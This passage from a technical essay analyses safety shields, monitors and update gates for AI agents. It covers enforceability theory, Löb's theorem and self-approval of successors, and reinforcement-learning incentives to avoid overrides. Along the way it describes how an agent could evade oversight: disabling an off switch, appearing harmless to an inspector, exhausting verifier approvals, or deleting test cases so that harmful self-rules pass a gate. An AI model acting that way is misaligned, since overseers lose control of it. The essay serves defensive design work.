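- An algorithm can decide which finite runs are beginnings of compliant runs.
- Every run that breaks the policy has a beginning that doesn't end in a merely observable event and that no continuation can make compliant.

The last requirement is that the monitor must still be able to act at the moment when the violation becomes certain. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. A monitor cannot prevent failures or stop time from passing, but it can enforce this rule by refusing logins. In another example, a delivery must follow each request within three time units. No monitor can enforce this rule because it cannot stop the clock, which is also why it cannot enforce Schneider's limit on waiting times.

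A shield that has just restarted can enforce "no administrator commands in the first three seconds" because it can block commands, but it cannot enforce "the power never fails" or "someone answers every alarm within three seconds".

By this criterion, even the rule that the tank never overflows is unenforceable. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the level may stay there or rise to 100, and the monitor can observe the rise but can't stop it. The tank's shield still prevents overflows by enforcing a stricter rule, that the valve never opens above 93 litres. This blocks some runs in which the tank wouldn't have overflowed. Basin and colleagues don't allow that, since they require a monitor to leave every compliant run alone. Shield designers usually accept this loss, and they must also accept it to keep an agent out of a cell from which a single power cut could lead to a breach.

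*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) refines the division by separating a monitor's ability to prevent an event from its ability to cause one. A monitor can block an agent's email but may be unable to write a suitable one. It can add a delay but cannot remove one that has already happened. For a shield, the important event is a restart. If the shield's supervisor can cause restarts, it can enforce the rule that a stopped shield must run again before the agent's next action. If it can only observe restarts, it can enforce this rule only by blocking the agent.

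An algorithm can sometimes determine whether a rule is enforceable. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is decidable for rules written as finite automata. It is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm may take exponential time on large automata. The problem is undecidable for rules written as pushdown automata, which also have an unlimited stack. A rule needs a stack if, for example, it requires the system to undo all its earlier steps in reverse order after a failure.

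### Rules about what the agent can learn

A shield that signs its files with a secret key relies on the rule that the agent must not learn the key. This rule fails Schneider's first condition because it isn't about single runs. Suppose the agent publishes the number 7. Whether this reveals anything about the key depends on what the agent would have published if the key had been different, which no record of the actual run can show. Rules that compare several runs are called hyperproperties. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that the guardrails of language-model agents check one run at a time, so they cannot enforce such rules.

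Blocking actions can even create a leak. Schneider observes that a set of runs may reveal nothing even though a subset of those runs reveals something. For example, suppose an agent sends 0 or 1 at random, regardless of the value of a secret bit, so the message carries no information about the bit. If a shield blocks the message 1 whenever the bit is 0, every 1 that gets through reveals that the bit is 1.

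*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no procedure can confirm all violations of confidentiality, and none can confirm all cases of compliance. The proof concerns programs that publish a sequence of values and may run forever. If the sequences for two different secrets agree so far, they may still differ later. If one sequence is shorter, the program may have stopped or may just be slow.

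Rewriting a program can enforce some of these rules. Hamlen and colleagues consider a directory with a secret file, where untrusted programs must behave exactly as they would if the file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this. Running the program in parallel with and without the file doesn't help, because the two runs may be equivalent overall without matching step by step, and the monitor might have to wait forever to find out whether they are. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing omits the file, without having to determine whether the program would have reacted to it. Hibbard's secure memory would protect a shield's key in a similar way.

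### Unchanged bytes and unchanged behaviour

A shield can stay intact in two senses. It has byte integrity if its stored bytes are the approved ones, and behavioural integrity if whatever program now runs in its place still enforces the safety rule. The example of cells 0 to 511 fits byte integrity, because each violation is a particular write, and comparing finitely many bytes shows whether one has happened.

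Behavioural integrity is much harder to check. For any program T, we can build a new shield that works like the finished shield from the corridor, but also runs T for one more step whenever the agent proposes an action, and permits everything once T halts. This new shield enforces G(position ≠ 3) exactly when T never halts, so an algorithm that recognised behavioural integrity in all programs would solve the halting problem.

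This is an instance of Rice's theorem (1953). If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem is about programs that compute functions, but *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows how to apply it to interactive programs by treating the whole history of an interaction as the output of a function. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that even if a program is known to have the property now, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will still have it after its next self-modification.

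A finite test can prove that a replacement shield is unsound, but no number of passed tests can prove that it is sound. The proof of unsoundness is a sequence of labels and proposed actions that ends with the shield permitting a breach. Pérez-Acle illustrates this with a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

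*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers certifiers, which are programs that always return an answer on whether a modified system is acceptable, and shows how to construct a candidate that any given certifier misjudges. In the case of shields, the candidate runs a copy of the certifier on its own code. It enforces the rule if the certifier rejects it and permits everything if the certifier approves it, so the certifier is wrong either way. But rejecting a sound shield is a far less serious mistake than approving an unsound one.

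Designers can still prove that a particular shield is correct, because Rice's theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for all programs. They can prove the original shield correct once and then check that its bytes haven't changed. For its behaviour to stay the same, the processor, the interpreter and any data it reads must also be unchanged. The byte check rejects even harmless changes, such as a recompiled version that does exactly the same thing.

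Behavioural integrity is decidable for finite automata. In the corridor, the finished shield's table permits three moves each in cells 0 and 1 and two in cell 2, and a checker only has to confirm that each of these eight moves leads to one of the three winning states. More generally, the checker can pair the new shield's states with those of the safety game and search for a reachable pair in which the shield permits a breach. For the water tank and a shield with 1,000 internal states, there are at most 602,000 pairs. The construction with T does not work here because a finite automaton can simulate T only within a fixed amount of memory. A simulation that returns to an earlier state will repeat for ever, and the checker can detect this.

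Every real computer is finite, so in principle this result applies to all of them. But a program with one kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many to check one by one. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes the same point about agents that call software tools. With N tools, M parameter values and K steps, a complete check may have to cover about M^(NK) cases. For two tools, ten values and ten steps, that is 10²⁰ cases.

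Whether a shield can be checked depends more on its format than on its size. A table is easy to check, but even a short program in a general-purpose language may be impossible to check. Ray finds a similar boundary for rules that count things. Spending caps and revoked permissions, whose counts only go up, can still be analyzed automatically, but two counters that can also go down are enough to make a basic question about a policy undecidable.

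### Broader claims of impossibility

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) draws much wider conclusions from the halting problem. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary program T and then harms humans, so it does harm exactly when T halts. The paper calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, and concludes that containment is incomputable.

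The program in this proof is nearly the same as the one that runs T and then writes to cell 0. A monitor that checks each operation would block the harmful one without determining whether T halts. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect way to judge in advance whether a program will cause harm, but it doesn't rule out a shield. The proof assumes that harm is a single recognisable operation, which makes monitoring easier than it may be in practice, since real harm may result from many ordinary actions or become apparent too late. The proof doesn't address these problems, which are serious for a shield and concern its specification and the interventions available to it.

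A common reply is that the result applies only to arbitrary programs, as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligent machine would be written in an unrestricted language and take the state of the world as its input. This is a good argument against relying on verification of the agent, but a much weaker one against shields, because designers can restrict the shield without changing the agent. The safety game accounts for every action the agent might choose, however the agent arrives at it. But the designers still need a finite abstraction that covers everything relevant in the world, and for a very capable agent that may be the harder requirement.

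Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, would restrict the agent as well. They propose building AI systems only from operations already proven to be aligned, and guaranteeing that every computation halts after finitely many steps. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, thinks people are unlikely to restrict the agents they build. The halting requirement is easy to justify for shields, since a shield that hasn't answered before its deadline has already failed.

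Nayebi's own impossibility result is about corrigible agents, which let people shut them down, don't interfere with the off switch, and create only sub-agents that behave in the same way. If an attacker can modify an agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide for every modified agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof again uses an agent that misbehaves exactly when some program halts. The problem remains undecidable even when the agent and its environment can consult the results of an oversight protocol, such as a debate between AI systems.

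To avoid this problem, Nayebi proposes checking only the next H steps. According to the paper, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. This claim seems too strong. An agent could flip n coins and misbehave only if the outcome satisfies a given logical formula. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when no outcome satisfies the formula, so the algorithm would also solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast method. Sampling can show that a violation is improbable, but an agent that misbehaves only after 60 heads in a row will pass almost any such test.

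A bounded check also doesn't cover what happens at step H + 1. By then the run may have reached a state with no permissible action left. The water tank, for example, can reach such a state two seconds after its valve opens at 94 litres. A short horizon is enough only if the check also establishes that the run ends in the winning region.

If all runs are finite, a monitor can in theory enforce any computable policy because, as Hamlen and colleagues explain, it can hold back every action until the run is over and then release or discard all of them. This is useless for a valve that has to open immediately. Pérez-Acle proves a related limit on checking programs in advance. Every rule becomes decidable if programs are limited to T steps, but a checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs. For a program that executes a billion instructions per second for a year, T is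 about 3 × 10¹⁶, so the check could take as long as the deployment.

Such hard cases are rare among programs chosen at random. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is less reassuring when the program under review comes from the agent, which could produce hard cases on purpose. A more elaborate certifier would still face them, since any sound set of approval rules that takes n bits to write down fails to approve some compliant program of roughly n bits.

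But a certifier doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle points out that it needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must accept and nothing it must reject. For replacement shields, that list could consist of all tables over the positions of the safety game in which a search finds no reachable breach. If designers require every new version to be such a table, they will reject many sound programs but get a correct answer about every shield they consider.

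## How to approve changes to the shield

Suppose the designers of the corridor's shield learn about the loose power plug. They write a new table that no longer permits going left in cell 0 and ask a coding agent to install it. If the present shield forbids every change to its own files, it blocks the repair. If it permits every change, the agent could instead install a table that permits every action. To allow repairs and stop sabotage, a shield has to evaluate its successor shield, the new version that would replace it.

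Judging a change to the shield is harder than judging a move in the corridor. The shield can look up where a move leads, but a successor will make thousands of decisions, one of which may be to approve its own successor.

### A suggester and a verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies this problem for agents that rewrite themselves. It starts from Orseau and Ring's framework, in which an agent's later versions are part of the environment. Such an agent can't assume that its later versions will behave well, so it needs an argument that they will.

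The agent makes one observation o and picks one action a, both from finite sets. Each action specifies what the agent does in the outside world, such as moving a valve, and which program runs next. Replacing the program and keeping it are therefore both ordinary actions. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o. Nobody has to compute this function, but the agent needs its definition in the language of set theory.

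The agent has a fallback policy that supplies a default action, such as "do nothing". A clever program that nobody fully trusts, the suggester, tries to improve on the default. It proposes an action a and a formal proof that EU(o, a) is at least as high as the expected utility of the default action. The proof is written in some theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A second program, the verifier, checks the proof, then executes a if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. As long as T's theorems are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

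This design is a post-shield with different names, where the suggester is the agent, the verifier is the shield and the fallback is the action that the shield substitutes. The undecidability of behavioural integrity is not a problem here, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard, and the verifier may reject any program that comes without one.

Fallenstein and Soares compare expected utilities and a shield enforces a rule, but the argument has the same form for both. Below, Safe(a) means that executing a leads to no breach of the safety rule in any environment the model covers.

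### What the verifier must prove about a successor

Now let the proposed action be the installation of a new verifier, with its own suggester, its own fallback and its own theory T′. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, lists what the present verifier must be able to prove in T before it can approve:

- The successor executes only its fallback or actions that come with a valid proof in T′.
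- The new fallback is at least as good as the old one.
- Whatever T′ proves is true.
- The installation works, so that the new program really runs afterwards.

The verifier can establish the first item by examining the successor's code. The last item depends on the machine, so a disk fault or another program that writes to the same place can make it false. Soares therefore also gives a weaker version, which includes the risk of a failed installation in the comparison. Suppose the old fallback has a value of 0.90, the new one has a value of 0.95, and a failed installation leaves the system at 0.20. If the installation fails with probability p, the verifier needs 0.20p + 0.95(1 − p) ≥ 0.90, so p may be at most 1/15. A strict safety rule doesn't allow this averaging and requires that a failed installation itself leave the system in a winning state, as in the tank restart at 31 litres with the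 valve closed.

The third item causes the trouble, because the natural choice is T′ = T. Most updates fix a bug or make the program faster and don't need to change the logic.

### Löb's theorem

Here □φ means "T contains a proof of φ". If T′ = T, the third item requires T to prove □φ → φ for every relevant statement φ. By Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The theorem holds for any theory that can handle basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise.

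The proof is short. It uses three facts about □, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ (the rule of necessitation). T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) (axiom K). And T proves □φ → □□φ (axiom 4). The proof also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself, constructed so that T proves ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

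1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □ψ → □φ, from line 3, because □ψ implies □□ψ.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, because line 5 is the statement equivalent to ψ.
7. □ψ, from line 6 by necessitation.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The derivation works for any sentence φ. If φ is the contradiction 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent", and the theorem implies that if T proves its own consistency, T is inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

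### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the new verifier differs from the present one only in checking proofs twice as fast. Both use the theory T and the same rule. The present verifier needs a proof in T that installing the new one is safe, and the obvious proof goes like this:

1. The successor executes its fallback or an action a for which it has checked a proof of Safe(a) in T.
2. The fallback is safe.
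3. For every other action a that the successor executes, □Safe(a) holds.
4. For every action a, □Safe(a) → Safe(a).
5. Therefore every action that the successor executes is safe.

T can prove the first two lines from the code and the model. Line 3 follows from line 1, and line 5 follows from the lines before it. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 4 for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. To prove line 4 for all actions, T would have to prove that all actions are safe, including opening the tank's valve at 99 litres. T doesn't prove this if its theorems are true. The verifier therefore rejects the faster version, although anybody who accepts T can see that the two versions are equally reliable. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013.

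Adding line 4 to T as an axiom makes things worse, because a theory that contains a statement of its own reliability is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. It then proves Safe(a) for every action, so the verifier permits everything.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a milder case, in which a machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns only that A is provable. To accept A, the machine must fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can predict the outcome. A shield could check proofs this way for single decisions, but not to approve a successor, because most of the proofs the successor will rely on don't exist yet.

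### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor causes the opposite failure. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

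This argument depends on line 4 of the failed proof. Without that line, an agent that uses ZFC cannot justify waiting and presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the obstacle is in this sense how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring back the paradox. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not easily solve the problem either. They report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and others, designed to get around the obstacle, runs into almost the same paradox.

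Shields are less exposed than planners to endless postponement because they enforce safety properties. "Someone eventually replaces the worn valve" is a liveness property, and each version of a system could put off the replacement forever. Adding a deadline, as in "Someone replaces the valve within 30 days", makes it a safety property. On day 30, waiting any longer would certainly break the rule, so a verifier whose theory is sound cannot approve the delay.

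A related failure can affect two shields that approve each other's updates. *Math for AI safety* describes a game between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other player cooperates, and Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This still holds if each program searches only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

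If each of two verifiers accepts an update whenever it can prove that the other accepts it, both will accept it, even if the update permits everything and neither has examined it. Requiring two signatures for an update therefore protects the system only if at least one signature depends on inspecting the update.

### Chains of theories

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor. Hibbard requires the successor's theory to prove a proper subset of the predecessor's theorems. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses Tₙ₊₁ would then build a successor that uses Tₙ.

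A verifier that uses T₃ has an axiom for line 4 if its successor uses T₂, so it can approve that successor. The successor can then approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. A system that starts at T₃ therefore gets three updates, but this argument justifies no further replacement because the verifier at T₀ has no axiom about the reliability of ZFC.

Fallenstein and Soares, whose example starts at level 7, don't find this solution particularly satisfactory, but it may be less bad in practice than it seems. A verifier that starts at level 1,000 could approve one update a week for 19 years. Starting that high requires no extra assumption, because the standard assumption of ZFC plus a strongly inaccessible cardinal implies that all the theories Tₙ are consistent.

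A more practical worry is that approvals become limited and the agent can use them up. An agent that submits a thousand pointless but valid updates leaves the verifier unable to approve an urgent repair. People would then have to install a new verifier from outside, a step that no proof in the old verifier covers.

A result by Fallenstein removes the limit for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a program can decide ψ for any given numbers. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves that every theorem of Tₙ₊₁ with this form is true. The index now goes up with each update, so the number of updates is unlimited.

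Safety properties fit this form well. "The tank never overflows" means that for every ℓ, no overflow happens within the first ℓ steps. If the model of the environment is computable, a program can check this for any given ℓ. The restriction that might hamper a general planner therefore barely limits a shield. However, each successor must use a different theory from its predecessor, so a verifier cannot approve an exact copy of itself.

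### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design for a system that uses proofs to decide when to rewrite itself. The system's initial program contains an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and whatever is known about the environment. The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a program called switchprog and a proof. If the proof shows that running switchprog now has higher utility than carrying on as before, the system runs it. Switchprog may then rewrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher.

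Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite a Gödel machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. Waiting includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the comparison already accounts for all such rewrites. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove.

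Fallenstein and Soares raise two objections to the Gödel machine. First, a Gödel machine meets the Löbian obstacle when it tries to turn into another Gödel machine with the same theory, since it would have to prove that its own theory is consistent. Second, it cannot prove that any rewrite beats carrying on without one. It can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might "prove" anything, including, by luck, a theorem that makes it adopt the best possible policy. Schmidhuber's relaxed criterion, which only requires a rewrite to be at least as good as carrying on, hardly helps when carrying on might turn out to be optimal.

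A shield can avoid the second objection by comparing an update with a fallback that is simpler than the shield's own future behavior. If the fallback is "close the valve and stop the agent", the verifier can prove facts about that fallback without reasoning about itself.

The design also depends on two conditions that the shield proof requires and Schmidhuber stipulates. Only one instruction can set the bit that starts switchprog, and the programs that search for proofs can write only to a reserved part of memory. On a shared computer, another process might set the bit, which would make the hardware axioms false.

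### Later proposals

Researchers call the general problem Vingean reflection. A system has to reason about successors that may be more capable than itself, so it can't predict exactly what they will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on making such reasoning reliable. This is difficult because the strongest remedies lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination (*A simple model of the Löbstacle*).

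*Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, compares several proposals. The two "waterfalls" use infinite sequences of theories. Model polymorphism lets a version of the agent rely on later versions' reasoning about later decisions, but never about the current decision. The first two rows of the table follow from the arguments above.

| Proposal | Number of replacements | Avoids the procrastination paradox | Can approve an exact copy |
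|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC at every step | None | Yes | No |
| T₃ down to T₀ | Three | Yes, after at most three delays | No |
| Marcello's waterfall | Unlimited | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Unlimited | Yes | No |
| Model polymorphism | Unlimited | Yes | Yes, but only for future decisions |

The last two proposals solve both of the original problems, so the notes describe harder tests. In the "notebook problem", a system proves a difficult statement, writes it down, and reads it a week later. The entry establishes only that the statement is provable, so the system has to redo the proof. A shield that keeps a list of approved versions would have the same problem, even if nobody could tamper with the list.

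One remedy, which the notes credit to Weaver, lets the system act on □Safe(a), □□Safe(a) and so on as if they were Safe(a), without adding a new rule of inference. This solves the notebook problem but doesn't remove the original obstacle. Weaver also shows that permissions of this kind have gaps. For any consistent theory S of the relevant kind, there are statements A(n) such that S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)" but doesn't prove "for every n, A(n)". So a system that reasons in S can prove that every case is provable and still be unable to prove the general claim.

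Weaver's own proposal replaces "provable" with "assertible", a notion with its own axioms. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it stays consistent because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. If the underlying theory is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Designers could therefore let a machine act on assertible statements, but they would have to judge for themselves that the underlying theory is sound, since the machine cannot supply that judgement.

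Another test in the notes is the "AI suicide problem". A system with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will be safe if it keeps running, and may then prefer to destroy itself. Shield designers can prevent this by making "keep the present shield" a default that needs no proof.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. The new logics describe what an agent knows and believes, so a verifier for software would still need a proof system built on them.

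Current work often uses the term "tiling". *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description by Abram Demski, says that a set of properties tiles if a predecessor and successor that both have them will avoid changing them through self-modification. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* starts from a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, in which an agent that knows all logical consequences never strictly prefers to modify itself. It shows that a small error in the agent's knowledge of its own future choice carries over to the result without growing. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research programme MATS, Demski now models human science and AI progress as two logical inductors, which are reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and asks when one should trust the other.

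### Successors that the shield can check directly

None of this is necessary for the repair in the corridor. The new table is the old one without "left" in cell 0, so the present shield can check its seven moves one by one, as with any finite table. It also has to confirm that every winning state still has at least one move. Checking the moves proves seven separate statements by calculation, so the shield never needs the claim that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from using statements it has already proved.

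More generally, a successor that only removes permitted actions always passes, as long as it leaves at least one action in every position it can reach. The shield can approve such a successor without a new search of the game.

The same check would also have accepted the old table, because the old game doesn't contain the plug. Suppose the designers add the plug to the game and later bolt the real plug to the wall. Going left is then harmless again, but the shield rejects the table that permits it until somebody changes the game. The shield can check a new table against a given model, but no calculation on the tables can establish whether the plug is really bolted, so a new model requires evidence about the machine.

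The direct check also works for updates to the checking program. If the successor brings a new program that approves tables, line 4 of the failed proof changes from "whatever T proves safe is safe" to "whatever table this program accepts is safe". T can prove this claim about one search algorithm like any other theorem about algorithms. A verifier that uses ZFC can also approve a successor that accepts proofs in Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory of whole numbers, because ZFC proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. The obstacle arises when the successor will act on any proof it finds in a theory as strong as the verifier's.

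*The Self-Improvement Problem* similarly concludes that, for certifiers in general, limiting the evaluation and the set of possible proposals removes the failures that come from self-reference, while better measures of quality don't. A shield that considers only tables up to a fixed size satisfies both limits.

Designers can also keep the checker fixed and let everything else change. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs and rewrites its own tools and workflow. A problem counts as solved only if the proof passes a trusted copy of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, whatever the agent reports. The agent cannot replace that copy, so nobody has to prove that a new version of Lean is reliable, but any bug in the copy stays until people fix it.

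### Gates that test changes

Most agents in use in 2026 have no formal specification that a verifier could prove anything about. They are language models inside a harness, the software that holds their instructions, memory and tools. Some of these agents rewrite parts of their harness, and several recent systems test such changes to decide whether to accept them.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent write new rules for its own behaviour after a failure. With the new rule in force, a separate gate reruns up to three recorded failures and up to two "protected" sessions, in which the agent had done well on some measure. The gate accepts the rule if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any of the sessions.

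In 16 runs with four models on office, command-line and customer-service tasks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate retired 1,062, including 383 that it rejected on the evidence of reruns. Of those 383, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only whether the original problem was fixed would have accepted all 211. This is a strong reason to test shield updates on old cases as well as on the bugs they fix.

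The test has limited power, however. If a rule spoils one in twenty of the sessions that used to go well, rerunning two of them at random will detect the damage only about 10% of the time. When reruns were impossible, the gate instead compared failure rates in the next three sessions. All four runs on the command-line tasks used this method, and the gate retired no rules in any of them. This method also keeps the untested rule in force during the trial. With a shield, the untested version would be the only protection, so its designers should run such trials in simulation.

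Individually acceptable changes can also add up to a harmful one. In one run, the agent's advantage over an unmodified agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules, each of which had passed the gate, grew from 13 to 70. A further check on the whole set of rules was meant to catch this, but it covered only recorded failures and looked for larger drops in single cases. Agents with the harness still had higher average scores in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test agents that kept all their rules without a gate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the gate.

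Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, work out how much data a statistical guarantee would require. In each of T rounds, the gate compares at most K candidates with the present version on m fresh tasks, which it draws independently of how the candidates came about. Loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true change in average loss for every candidate is at most the measured change plus

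√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

The gate accepts a candidate only if this sum is negative. With 10 candidates in each of 100 rounds and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.14 for 1,000 tasks, so the gate would reject any measured improvement smaller than that. To accept improvements of 0.05, it needs about 8,000 fresh tasks per round, or 800,000 in total. The number of tasks needed per round grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so 10,000 rounds would need about 11,600 tasks each.

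The guarantee has further limits. If the program that scores the tasks can be wrong by up to η, a candidate must improve by an additional 2η. With η = 0.03, the required improvement rises from 0.05 to 0.11. Small permitted losses also add up, so twenty updates that may each worsen an old skill by 0.01 can together worsen it by 0.2. Finally, the bound applies to an average, but a safety rule covers every case. An update could lower the average loss by 0.15 and still make the tank overflow once in ten thousand runs.

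Tayebati and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both place the gate where the agent can't change it. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, the agent's tools cannot edit the gate, the scoring program, the recorded cases or the log of accepted rules. They also assume that the agent doesn't try to get around these limits. Wei and colleagues let candidates change their internal checks but never the final assessment. Both designs rely on isolation, which here has to cover more than the shield. An agent that could delete the protected sessions would get harmful rules accepted, each with a complete record of the tests it had passed.

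The statistics also assume that the agent has no influence on which tasks arrive. Wei and colleagues draw the tasks from a distribution that the agent doesn't affect, and *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the same distribution of user tasks for every version of the agent. The assumption may be false for an embedded agent. A support agent that answers difficult questions curtly may soon receive fewer of them, and later versions would then face an easier test.

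For robots, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and authorisation checks out of the agent's reach. The gate would then decide on changes to the agent's skills and instructions, and only people could replace the shield.

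## How the agent's learning rule affects whether it tampers

Shields and gates limit what an agent can do to its own safeguards, but whether the agent tries to get past them depends partly on how it learns. Two agents with the same rewards and shield can behave differently beside an off switch because their learning algorithms treat blocked actions differently.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

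*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models agents whose chosen actions may be changed before they are executed. Its modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds one function to an ordinary MDP, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent follows policy π. In an ordinary MDP, the environment executes whatever action the agent picks, so P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy picks a. With a post-shield, a forbidden action is never executed, and the probability that the policy picks it is added to the probability that the substitute action is executed.

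P_A can depend on the whole policy, not only on the chosen action. The model therefore covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets it act only if the inspection goes well. It also covers worn-out motors and damage the agent does to itself.

An agent can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that it doesn't trigger them, for example by looking harmless to the inspector. Langlois and Everitt say an algorithm has an "adversarial state incentive" if it favours policies that do the first, and an "adversarial policy incentive" if it favours policies that do the second. Both terms describe which policies an algorithm settles on, so they apply even to very simple programs.

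### What each algorithm converges to

Three of the four algorithms in the analysis keep a table Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, each algorithm moves the entry for the executed action towards a target, the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The algorithms differ in how they value s′.

Q-learning uses the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions in the next state, including those that the environment would override. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the MDP without overrides. The learned policy acts as if its actions were never overridden, so it has neither incentive.

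Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action. When actions can be overridden, a′ could be either the action the policy picks in s′ or the action the environment executes. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy picks and converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the executed action, so its values include the effect of future overrides. Its policy still picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is the value of that action if it is executed. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the present one, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

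Evolution strategies try out whole policies, without keeping a table, and shift towards those that earned the most reward. The best policy by this standard earns the most reward with the overrides in place, so both incentives are present.

Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. In one example, the environment overrides action 3 only if the policy picks it with certainty. Action 3 has the highest value unless the policy always picks it, in which case another action does.

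Leike and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the important distinction was between on-policy algorithms, which evaluate the policy they are following, and off-policy ones such as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

### Three tests

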